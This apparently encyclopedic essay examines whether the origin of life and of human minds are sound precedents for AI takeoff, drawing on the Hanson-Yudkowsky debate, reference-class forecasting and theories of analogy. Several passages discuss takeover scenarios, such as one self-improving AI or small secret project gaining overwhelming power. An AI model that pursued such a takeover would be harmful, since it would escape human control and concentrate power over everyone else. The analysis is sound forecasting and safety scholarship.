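# The Origin of Life and of Human Minds as Precedents for AI Takeoff

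## The questions about AI and the past events used to answer them

Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of what people do, and that changed the world as much as farming or factories did, would be new. Some forecasters have looked for precedents among the largest changes of the past: the origin of life, the evolution of human minds, the start of farming, and the Industrial Revolution. The best-known argument over these precedents took place in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory, debated whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts from that debate ("foom" is slang for such a rapid rise).

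Hanson and Yudkowsky both appealed to the deep past but reached opposite conclusions. Hanson counted four times when growth had sped up sharply: the first animal brains, the first humans, farming and industry. He expected the next speed-up to involve a whole economy of competing firms and machines. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-written program would leap from near powerlessness to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky thought that leap was a serious possibility (Hanson took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%), and he thought Hanson had chosen the wrong events. Farming, he wrote, "sets too low a standard". He was willing to compare a self-improving AI only to the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

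They agreed that long-term trends are suggestive of the future "but not strongly so", and Hanson put the chance that his series of speed-ups would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. When a magazine printed an article of his with an opening that said flatly that another great upheaval was expected, he complained on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Yudkowsky, that in his last draft he had written only that one "may" follow.

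They used precedents because they had nothing better. The event has not happened, so nobody can check a theory of it directly, and experts' forecasts of its date lie decades apart. Hanson gave a further reason in *Outside View of Singularity*, posted on Overcoming Bias in June 2008. He argued that people who imagine in detail how a future event will unfold forget how quickly their errors accumulate, so he thought it worth seeing how much could be learned from past cases without those details (an "outside view"). Yudkowsky wanted less from history, only a rough idea of how large an event to expect. He distrusted applying past growth curves to a world with different causes at work.

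### When, how fast, and for whom

These arguments often mix three separate questions: when advanced AI will arrive, how fast the world will change after that, and whether one group will end up with the gains.

A *timeline* is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level. Some researchers have used growth history to make such forecasts. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, read historical trends as pointing to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another 150 years. Ten years later, he used the statistics of past speed-ups and judged the next one "perhaps overdue" already. Such different dates from the same careful author should lower confidence in both.

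*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world. How long it lasts is a separate question from when it starts. AI might reach human level late in the century and transform the world within a month, or reach it soon and then take decades to change much, because factories, laws and habits change slowly.

Another question is who gains. Hanson called this "transition inequality", while Yudkowsky preferred to speak of local versus global takeoff. They debated this question when they resumed their argument in person in 2011. Asked to state the motion, Yudkowsky recalled it as whether "a very small nucleus" would control all the resources or a large part of society would share them, and he left the date "undetermined". Hanson had noted in June 2008 that the two did not appear to disagree about timing, and that Yudkowsky had not yet said anything about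 inequality.

People understandably merge the last two questions, because speed affects the outcome, but secrecy and the ease of copying affect it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of this debate and a later one, links a fast takeoff to a single actor in complete control, and a slow one to the usual competition among companies and governments. Hanson pointed out that if an AI needed two years to become overwhelming and the world noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

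The origin of life helps answer only one of these questions, that of who gains. It is an extreme case of a single winner, since in Yudkowsky's telling every living thing we know of descends from the first replicator (the first molecule, or ring of molecules, that made copies of itself), and Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any others on Earth. It doesn't help date advanced AI, because it happened once, after some nine billion years in which, as Yudkowsky put it, nothing much happened, and there was no earlier event of the kind from which to measure an interval. Nor can it be taken literally as a guide to speed, since about two billion years separate the first cells from the first complex ones, and nobody expects a takeoff to last that long.

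One lineage can therefore take over completely, even if it does so slowly. For AI, Hanson instead forecast growth far faster than today's, with leads too short and information leaking too easily for any one project to rule the rest.

### Measuring speed

The usual measure of growth is *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* years, the quantity multiplies by 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years. At that rate, it grows about 2.8% a year and sixteenfold in a century. If output doubled every month, it would double twelve times in a year and become 4,096 times as large.

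The example of monthly doubling has a precedent in Hanson's work. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that was circulating by 2004, he put the doubling time of world output over the last century at about fifteen years, some sixty times faster than under farming. Econlib (2008) quoted the forecast he later based on such comparisons, which was that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 and the economy would come to double somewhere between every week and every month. That range does not quite follow from a fifteen-year doubling time, which would shorten to between about three weeks and three months. It does follow from six years, the doubling time that Hanson thought the industrial economy was still slowly approaching, so he probably started from that figure.

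Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took up the gradualist side a decade after Hanson, defined a slow takeoff by doubling times. He predicted that world output would complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within one year. The definition sets no date, so it is compatible with almost any timeline. "Slow" is relative, since a four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate. Astral Codex Ten explains that the practical difference is how much warning people would get. In a slow takeoff, governments would see the change coming and researchers could test weaker systems first, whereas in a fast one they would have only what they had prepared beforehand. Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

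Measured in doubling times, Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions in their 2008 debate were closer on speed than their reputations suggest. Astral Codex Ten describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and Yudkowsky as expecting one that takes between a few hours and a few years. Yet Hanson had written that the next transition would take "a few years at most". Near the end of their published exchange, Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that one AI could double its capability some sixty times in about a week, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that his core argument did not require one-week speed and would still hold for a two-year takeoff. Sixty doublings in two years is one every twelve days, which is within Hanson's range for the doubling time of the world economy.

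That comparison is rough. Yudkowsky doubted that so much growth would fit into a week, except at the end, once the AI had molecular manufacturing, and he expected some years of ordinary development before the fast part began. But the comparison does suggest that the deeper disagreement was about whether one machine would be doubling or everything at once.

A *transition* is a past change after which some measured capacity grew much faster than before. A *discontinuity* is a jump far above what extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted. An event may be either, both or neither. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) blurred this distinction by using "singularity" for an overwhelming departure from prior trends and applying the word to all four of his speed-ups. Yudkowsky objected that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word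 "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

Whether people see a discontinuity depends on what they measure. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a third-tier journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it makes society unrecognisable. The rate of progress is the same throughout, and someone with the right measure could have drawn the curve in advance. Conversely, the blog's graph of British output over the centuries is a smooth curve with no visible break, although few historians would deny that there was a very large change in industry.

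### The candidate events

Six events, or clusters of events, supply nearly all the precedents. The dates below are Hanson's from 2008, and they are rough.

| Event | Approximate date | Main doubt about the date | Whose precedent in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.8 billion years ago | This is a date for cells; the first replicator came earlier, by an unknown margin | Yudkowsky's |
| Complex cells and sex | 1.8 billion and 1.1 billion years ago | Fossils are scarce, and sex leaves little direct trace in them | Neither's main case |
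| Animals with brains | 600 million years ago | The same figure serves for the first animals of any kind, with or without brains | Hanson's |
| The human lineage | 2 million years ago | Anything from 7 million to tens of thousands, depending on what counts as human | Both |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | A round number for a change that spread over millennia | Hanson's |
| Industry | 200 years ago | No single starting moment | Hanson's |

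The oldest dates are the least reliable. Hanson and Yudkowsky cite a 1994 paper by the paleobiologist J. William Schopf for the fossil record, and three decades of later work may have changed any of its figures. A fossil also shows only that something existed by a certain date, so an older find can push back the estimate of when it first appeared. Hanson thought it more likely than not that life began before the Earth did. If so, we can learn little from the first cells on Earth about when or where replication started.

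Complex cells and sex are in the table for a different reason from the other events. Yudkowsky cited sex as a rare case in which a product of evolution changed how evolution works, by letting it recombine genes as well as mutate them. He was inclined to count the first cells too, but he never offered complex cells or sex as a match for AI. Hanson then asked whether such changes coincided with the largest speed-ups in the record. He thought the fossil dates did not strongly support the idea, and Yudkowsky replied that fossils are a poor measure of how fast evolution was producing new designs.

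The recent dates are also imprecise, though this matters less. Elsewhere, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson dated the start of foragers with culture to "a few million years ago" and the start of industry to "a few hundred". Moving the start of industry from 200 years ago to 300 changes little when the gaps between his four events range from hundreds of millions of years to about ten thousand.

The human lineage is a harder case, and it is the only event that both Hanson and Yudkowsky appealed to. Astral Codex Ten counts about seven million years of intermediate steps between chimpanzees and people. Hanson's date of two million years ago falls within that period. To illustrate a sudden leap, Yudkowsky pointed to the much better tools and artifacts that appeared with modern humans only a few tens of thousands of years ago, though he granted that the time since the split from chimpanzees left room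 for a good deal of gradual change. The earliest and latest of these starting points differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and anyone judging how suddenly human abilities arose has to choose one.

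## What makes a past event evidence about a new one

Anyone who compares AI with the past has to decide which events are comparable, and that choice can matter more than any error in the dates. A *reference class* is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the chances in a new case. Depending on which reference class AI is placed in, a transformed world can look nearly impossible or overdue.

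### One event, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every individual thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes. One of his examples was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the class of Englishmen aged fifty and to the class of consumptives, but the records for consumptives give him a lower chance. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer can often follow that advice, but it doesn't settle which class to use when there are good figures for Englishmen of fifty and for consumptives but none for people who are both.

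Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency, and that we should treat every probability as conditional from the start. On that view, nobody can use history to estimate the chance of a fast takeoff until they say which description of AI the chance is conditional on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes statistical tools that can ease the problem across many predictions made at once. The tools can't solve it for an individual case, such as a takeoff.

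People can disagree widely about which past events are evidence about a new one, as they did in a dispute on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In January 2010, a user called taw argued that nobody should expect AI to bring about a "singularity", because that expectation belongs to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which taw claimed had a success rate of 0% (quoted in Yudkowsky 2010, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*).

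Readers replied that taw had picked the wrong class, and that AI might belong with the enormous changes in society that did happen, such as industrialisation. One reader narrowed this to changes that depended on how people process and spread information, and AI looks like a natural next member of that class. Yudkowsky responded by putting taw's doubts in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", to which he gave the same success rate of zero. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

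taw and the readers were counting different things. taw counted predictions, and a prediction can fail. The readers counted changes that had already happened, so their class has a success rate of 100% by construction, and nobody can learn from it how often an expected change fails to arrive. What both sides needed was a list of large technological forecasts, written down beforehand, with the failures left in. One reader asked for exactly that.

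taw's zero is too strong even on its own terms. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* successes in *n* cases. Fifty failures out of fifty then give 1/52, or about 2%, which is low but well worth an argument when the event is this large. The rule also assumes that the cases are interchangeable, and the readers denied that religious prophecies and engineering forecasts are.

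Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that people can find a precedent for any outcome afterwards. If a single AI far outpaces everything else, they can say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they can say it resembled farming. If nothing happens, they can compare the prediction to the apocalypse foretold in the Book of Daniel.

### Where counting past cases works

Still, counting past cases works very well in some fields. The *outside view*, or *reference class forecasting*, means setting aside the details of the present case and predicting from how similar cases turned out. The *inside view* means predicting from an understanding of those details. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates both with an example from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993), in which a team is estimating how long it will take to design a curriculum. The team can study its own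 plans or ask how long earlier teams took.

The example came from Kahneman's own life. His team expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked a member who knew of comparable teams, that member recalled that about 40% had given up. The others had needed at least seven years, and Kahneman's team took eight.

Psychologists call this habit of underestimating how long one's own tasks will take the *planning fallacy*. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked university students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 56. Yudkowsky's 2010 post recounts similar experiments. People who described exactly where, when and how they would shop for Christmas expected to finish more than a week before the holiday, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before,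 so the people with detailed plans made the worse forecast. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the experimenters asked about earlier essays, the students said they had finished those one day before the deadline too, so they already had the information they needed but had not used it.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, and his colleagues found the same pattern in construction projects. They compared forecast and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, and about nine in ten had cost more than planned. Flyvbjerg turned the finding into a procedure for estimating costs. Planners collect finished projects of the same type, work out how far each one went over budget, and raise the new estimate until the remaining risk of an overrun is one that the sponsor will accept. They do not lower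 the estimate even if they have reasons to expect the new project to go better than the others.

Yudkowsky accepts all of this. He imagines a student who planned to finish three assignments ten, nine and ten days early but finished them one, one and two days early. The student plans to finish the next one eight days early, and Yudkowsky would bet on one day early. He compares the bet to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. The new assignment resembles the past ones about as closely as they resemble each other, much the same causes are at work each time, and planners are known to underestimate how long they will take.

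Past transitions in intelligence provide very little evidence about a new one. There are perhaps half a dozen cases, and each changed the conditions under which the next occurred. Nobody was there to forecast the early ones, so we have no record of whether forecasts of such events tend to be too early or too late.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, made the point through an invented dialogue. His Plato argues that since waking follows sleep, life must follow death, and he dismisses every objection as special pleading, like that of a project manager who is running late. His opponent, Phaecrinon, asks why life isn't more like a candle, which doesn't relight the day after it burns out. Phaecrinon considers it a warning sign when there are many reference classes and no agreed way to choose among them. He also thinks the method gradually weakens as the new case becomes less like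 the old ones. Someone who has watched many people sleep for eight hours can predict that another person will do the same, but should be less confident about a cat. Plato has a good reply, that the guess about the cat may be poor but still the best available to someone with no other data.

### Strong and weak inside views

Yudkowsky argues that the way to forecast an event with no close precedents depends on how well anyone understands its causes. In *The Weak Inside View*, a November 2008 post, he divided forecasting problems into three kinds.

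| Method | When Yudkowsky would use it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Strong inside view | People know precisely how each part behaves, as with the path of the first moon rocket or the design of a new computer chip | An exact result, even for something nobody has built before |
| Outside view | People have done the same kind of task many times, and optimism and unforeseen trouble are common | A range of likely results, taken from past cases |
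| Weak inside view | The thing is new and the underlying causes have changed | A loose statement about direction, and only where the reasons are lopsided |

He put AI in the last row and used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years, to illustrate why. In 2008, he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence, because every data point came from the work of human engineers, whose brains all ran at the same speed. If minds that thought a million times faster replaced those engineers, he argued, progress should speed up. He would not say by how much, or even that growth would stay exponential.

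This kind of claim is modest and easy to defend, but it has no track record. Yudkowsky wondered how such reasoning had fared when it conflicted with plain extrapolation, and could not think of a case. A reader later asked whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view beats chance, and doubted it. The experiments on theses and shopping gave people a reason to trust the outside view for those tasks, but nobody has run comparable experiments on loose causal reasoning about new things. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts made by extrapolating from one great transition to the next, either.

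### The hammer and the hemlock

Hanson rejected the choice between shallow resemblances and deep causes. Commenting on Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* in June 2008, he objected that what looks like a surface similarity to one person may be a causal similarity to someone who knows the right theory. He developed this objection in November in the post *Abstraction, Not Analogy*.

An abstraction, in Hanson's sense, neglects some details to emphasise others. Its value depends on the question, so no feature is deep or superficial in itself. How hard a hammer hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy lost in recoil. How easy it is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, while its value as decoration depends on texture and colour. A mask with the same texture and colour is therefore a good guide to how the hammer would look on a wall,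 but a poor guide to how easy it is to carry. Hanson thought the useful abstractions for the creation of machine minds came from academic studies of innovation and economic growth. In those terms, he claimed, the arrival of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds.

Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), replied the next day that the hammer was a bad example, because Hanson had assessed it directly each time and had never predicted anything about it from the behaviour of other objects. He argued that the tool kit also counted against Hanson. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume and mass but is a nuisance to carry, so shape belongs on the list with them. People see this at once because they picture somebody trying to fit the pin into the kit, and this causal picture corrects the abstraction.

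Yudkowsky then described two ways of predicting that Socrates will die when he drinks hemlock. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to know that coniine, a poison in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, which would be enough to predict his death even if nobody had drunk hemlock before. He wrote that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry "would already rest on causal reasoning". If so, a forecaster who offers an outside view of AI has already used an inside view to decide what belongs in the group, and should explain that inside view.

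One reader complained that Yudkowsky had made the comparison unfair by setting a five-year-old's reasoning against a graduate's. The complaint has some merit. Someone with good records of a hundred hemlock drinkers can predict what will happen to the next one without knowing chemistry, and will do better than a bad chemist. The chemist also relies on the past, but on how organic molecules behaved rather than on what happened to earlier drinkers. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Hanson's post, writing that causal models can work for a new thing as long as its parts are similar enough to parts we know. The quality of a weak inside view therefore depends on how well the forecaster knows the parts, and nobody in 2008 knew the parts of a self-improving AI as well as chemists know molecules.

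Hanson did have a cause in mind. In the comments, he described the shared feature as a sudden speed-up in a largely autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and said thousands of researchers had tested the relevant ideas over decades. This defence deserved more credit than it got. But economists tested those ideas mostly on recent human economies, and the argument was about whether the ideas also hold for the first animal brains or for software that rewrites itself.

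### What philosophers require of an analogy

Philosophers have studied the same problem in their work on analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of the argument. Two things are alike in certain known respects and the first has some further feature, so the second plausibly has that feature or a similar one. In 1785, Thomas Reid used this kind of argument to suggest that the other planets might support life, since like the Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

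A past event can resemble a new one in many ways without being evidence about it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that the relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between lines. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that congruent lines are too.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a remedy. She distinguished the similarities between two things from the connections among the features of each, and required those connections to be causal, so the shared features must help cause the feature that the argument predicts. Reid's argument looks weaker under this rule, since he would have to show that having a moon or turning on an axis has something to do with life. Hesse also ruled out analogies between things known to differ in an essential way.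 Physicists had learned a great deal about heat by treating it as a flowing fluid, but on her account the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

Her causal rule is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed rods attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning. This was a good guess, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods. But Franklin then proposed an experiment to test his guess, and such a test is harder to arrange for an AI takeoff.

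Paul Bartha, another philosopher, set out two looser conditions in 2010. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the feature that the argument predicts. This connection need not be causal, and in mathematics it might be a proof. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. Suppose we know that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would list what the proof for the square depends on and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions, rather than count the similarities between boxes and rectangles.

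The same procedure works on the precedents for AI. Someone might argue that one AI will displace all others because the first replicator displaced everything else. Under Bartha's conditions, we must first ask why the replicator won. Yudkowsky's explanation was that nothing else in the universe was searching for better designs. An AI would not have that advantage in a world full of engineers, companies and other AIs, so anyone making this argument needs another reason to expect a single winner.

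No general formula determines when a past event is evidence about a new one. The philosopher of science John Norton holds that each sound analogy rests on particular facts about the cases, as Galileo's inference that the moon has mountains rested on the fact that light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha (2020), replying to Norton, agreed that no universal scheme exists.

Philosophers also distinguish between analogies that raise the probability of a conclusion and those that only show an idea deserves investigation. Darwin claimed little more than the second for his comparison of natural selection with animal breeding, which he thought made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". Yudkowsky's use of the origin of life as a rough guide to scale is similarly modest. Hanson derived a doubling time from past growth speed-ups, and the cases compared need to be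 much more alike to support a number like that.

### The case against the term "outside view"

By the time language models renewed interest in these arguments, people were using "outside view" to mean many different things. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommended that they stop using the phrase. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had written a long and admiring summary of forecasting research two years earlier. His 2021 piece opens with a remark he had heard, that nobody has ever seen a takeoff by human-level AI and so everyone must use the outside view to understand it. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be far more effective if there had been plenty of takeoffs to count.

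He listed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, what people had called an outside view. Some had counted similar cases. Others had extended a trend, averaged several methods, deferred to a survey, corrected for a bias by an amount they had guessed, or felt that an idea sounded too strange to be true. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the experiments had shown that counting similar cases beats planning, and that people were using the prestige of that result to support methods nobody had tested. He wanted them to name the method they were using, whether it was a reference class, a trend, an analogy or an intuition.

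A critical reviewer thought Kokotajlo went too far in proposing to give up the term "outside view", since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes to give those up. Another reader kept using both "outside view" and "inside view", because looking for patterns is different from looking for mechanisms. But that reader agreed that calling Hanson's step from farming and industry to AI an "outside view" overstated the strength of the reasoning.

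In the comments, Yudkowsky proposed that if a new case differs from the members of a class by more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. This is a good rule, and it explains why the student's next essay belongs with the earlier ones and the cat does not belong with the people.

But a forecaster can get around this rule by defining the class loosely. A class that includes both the first brains and the cotton mill is so loose that almost anything fits in it, including AI. Events that different are a weak guide to what the next one will be like, so the forecaster should predict a wider range of outcomes.

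### Five tests for a precedent

These arguments suggest five tests for anyone who wants to use past events to put a number on AI.

1. The past cases and the new one share a mechanism, and that mechanism produces the outcome in question. This is roughly what Hesse and Bartha ask for. Resemblances that play no part in producing the outcome, like the moons in Reid's argument, don't count.

2. The forecaster fixes the rule for membership before looking at the outcomes, and then counts every case that meets it. Yudkowsky's Plato worries that managers would otherwise compare their projects only with projects that finished on time. Reference class tennis is possible because the players choose their classes with the desired answer in view.

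3. The new case lies no further from the members than they lie from each other. If the members are themselves far apart, the forecast should be correspondingly vague.

4. Nobody has filtered the sample by outcome. A list of great changes that happened fails this test, because it leaves out the changes that people expected and never saw. The history of life on Earth may fail it too, since only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone to write the history.

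5. The forecaster measures one quantity throughout. Flyvbjerg compared actual cost with forecast cost for every bridge and railway. Records of economic output do not reach back to the first brains, so a series that runs from brains to industry has to change its measure somewhere along the way.

A commenter under *The Outside View's Domain* illustrated several of these failures with a joke. He compared Hanson's argument to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from a steady decline over the last four winners, with one year's contest missing and the measurements taken from other people in each winner's country. Hanson's growth series deserves a more careful hearing than that, but these are the right faults to look for.

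Flyvbjerg's railways pass all five tests, or come close. Probably no set of past transitions does, because there are so few and they have so little in common. A comparison that fails some of the tests may still show that a kind of event is possible, or point to a cause worth studying, but it can't give a trustworthy percentage or doubling time.

The obvious objection is that applying these tests takes the causal judgement that the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary, since somebody has to decide whether two events share a mechanism and how far apart they are. If this objection holds, Yudkowsky was right, and we might as well argue about causes from the start.

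The objection is largely correct about mechanism and distance, but it has less force against the other tests. Someone with no theory of intelligence can still check whether a forecaster wrote the membership rule down first, left the failures in, and kept to one unit of measurement. Where judgement is unavoidable, stating it openly still helps, because people who disagree about a cause can at least look for evidence of it. As Phaecrinon says, people who hold rival "self-evident" classes have no way to settle their disagreement.

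Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who replies that they may only be "coming to agreement on folly". Plato has a point, because two forecasters who share a mistaken theory of how minds improve will approve each other's comparisons on both mechanism and distance. They are more likely to discover the mistake if they also list past cases that don't fit the theory.

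## The origin of life as a precedent

Yudkowsky had a theory of why a few past events mattered so much more than the rest. His clearest case was the origin of life, which he described in *The First World Takeover* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of his posts in the debate with Hanson. Hanson replied that he had no important disagreement with this history, but the two disagreed about what it implies for AI.

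### How copying with errors became a search

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the universe before life. How common something was then depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it lasted, so there were many stars and helium atoms. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass that advantage on to later stars. Each new object formed by much the same chance process, without building on earlier successes.

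He measured improbability in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of random arrangements that would do as well. A 40-bit pattern should turn up about once in 2^40, or roughly a trillion, random tries. A 1,000-bit pattern would take about 10^301 tries. The visible universe holds only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody should expect to find such a pattern by luck. A butterfly surely has well over 1,000 bits of improbability.

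Copying raises these odds. Yudkowsky supposed that a replicator has a 10^-30 probability of forming by accident and then makes ten billion copies of itself, which raises the chance of coming across the pattern to 10^-20. He cared much more about the copying errors, because each one produced a slightly different design. Designs that copied themselves better became more common, and errors in copying them produced further variations. This process was the first cumulative search. The argument is the same whether the replicator was a strand of RNA or a ring of chemicals.

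The last step in the argument is that nobody could have predicted this by extending earlier trends. Yudkowsky imagined a disembodied spirit that had watched the universe up to that point. The spirit might have worked out the consequences from the behaviour of atoms, but not from a graph of the previous nine billion years. He didn't claim that he would have done better. He might have expected the replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop, and the idea of a squirrel would have seemed insane to him.

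Yudkowsky added a thought experiment to show that the search mattered more than the quantity of living matter. In it, the early replicators have multiplied until they weigh a few tons, and then somebody replaces them all with a few dozen modern cells, such as an alga and a bacterium, and perhaps a roundworm with its 302 neurons. Life now weighs almost nothing, but in his view it has advanced by billions of years, because the new cells contain the results of all the searching in between. He thought they would make up the lost weight in "a handful of easy doublings". The number is closer to sixty if a bacterium weighs a trillionth of a gram, but that is still only two months at one doubling a day.

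One reader pointed out that the worm would starve because the deletion had removed its food. A worm also needs oxygen, which earlier organisms took a very long time to put into the air. Some good designs are useless until slower processes have prepared their surroundings, and an AI with excellent designs for machines might likewise have to wait for mines and factories.

Another reader objected that lifeless things search too, since lightning finds a short path to the ground and rainwater finds one to the sea. That's true, but a river that finds a good route doesn't make other rivers better at finding theirs. Yudkowsky's claim still holds if he means a search whose results accumulate and spread.

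A third, stronger objection is that the spirit had no idea that anything like life was possible, whereas people have been discussing machine intelligence for decades, and Hanson already expected a huge change, probably through computer emulations of human brains. The origin of life shows that an event can overturn every forecast when the forecasters have no concept of it, but it is a much weaker precedent for an event that they are already debating.

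### The level that does the searching

Yudkowsky used the term *optimization process* for anything that can find rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection and human thought are both examples. In a June 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he distinguished the designs such a process produces (the object level) from the structure of the process itself (the meta level). For natural selection, the object level includes cats and butterflies, and the meta level is the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, which is far simpler than a cat.

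Evolution improves organisms such as cats all the time but almost never improves its own way of working. Yudkowsky's main exception was sex. *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, a textbook by the physicist David MacKay (2003), estimates the effect of sex in a simplified model where each bit of a genome contributes separately to fitness. Without sex, a population gains at most about one bit of useful information per generation, whatever the size of its genome. With sex, it can gain about √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of bits in the genome, which is 10,000 times as fast for a genome of 100 million bits. Sex also raises the size of genome that selection can protect from copying errors, from about 1/*m* to about 1/*m*², where *m* is the error rate per bit. Real genes interact, so the 10,000 shouldn't be taken literally, but the model shows how a small change in the method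 of searching can matter more than many good designs.

Yudkowsky argued that human brains are a second optimization process with the same limitation. People invented writing and science, which improved how they think, but nobody has redesigned the brain itself. The first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it. Yudkowsky called the brain's design a "protected" level because these inventions left it unchanged. An AI that understood its own program could improve the part that makes the improvements, so that part would no longer be protected. He thought this would break with all of history since the first replicator.

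He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance *x* it has covered grows linearly. If its speed is instead proportional to *x*, then d*x*/d*t* = *kx* and *x* grows exponentially. He compared evolution and human science to the labourer, and said that self-improvement would fold the graph in on itself.

But a closed feedback loop does not guarantee fast growth. Suppose that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*a*, where *a* measures how well gains feed back into further gains. If *a* is 1/2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *a* is 1, doublings come at a steady interval. If *a* is 3/2, each takes only about 0.7 times as long as the last, and doublings keep getting faster until something outside the equation stops them. Gains can also stop early, as when an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster,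 processes its own code. The compiler then runs faster but is no better at finding improvements, so a second pass gains little or nothing.

Yudkowsky knew this, and asked why nobody can keep making such a compiler faster by running it on itself. He expected the curve for a self-improving AI to be either nearly flat or explosive, with only a narrow range in between for a smooth takeoff. That is a claim about *a*, which the origin of life can't settle. His argument against steeply diminishing returns was that natural selection had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step, so this part of his case rests on the human precedent.

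The theory did give Yudkowsky a reason to reject Hanson's forecast. Hanson had estimated the next doubling time without specifying which invention would cause it. Yudkowsky replied that a series of drugs, each worth five IQ points, might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years, because they would barely affect the protected level, while an AI that rewrote itself might shorten it to less than a month. He thought any single estimate had to be much too fast for the drugs or much too slow for the AI, or both. He also called all of this "still mere analogic reasoning".

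### A conversation before there were people

On 23 November 2008 he presented the same idea as a comic dialogue, *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Two characters who have seen the universe but never an intelligence, not even their own, argue about some apes that have begun to talk. Believer thinks that brains building on each other's ideas will design complex machines in centuries. Skeptic asks whether that means brains are 50% faster than natural selection and might take the lead after another eight billion years, but Believer has in mind a factor of a thousand.

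Skeptic raises good objections. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. Evolution has to test a mutation on huge numbers of real animals, and Believer can't explain how a brain would skip the tests. He says brains use "abstraction" to learn about designs they haven't tried, and Skeptic asks whether the power comes from a potion or an amulet. When Skeptic asks how brains could make anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, Believer can answer only that they'll think of a way.

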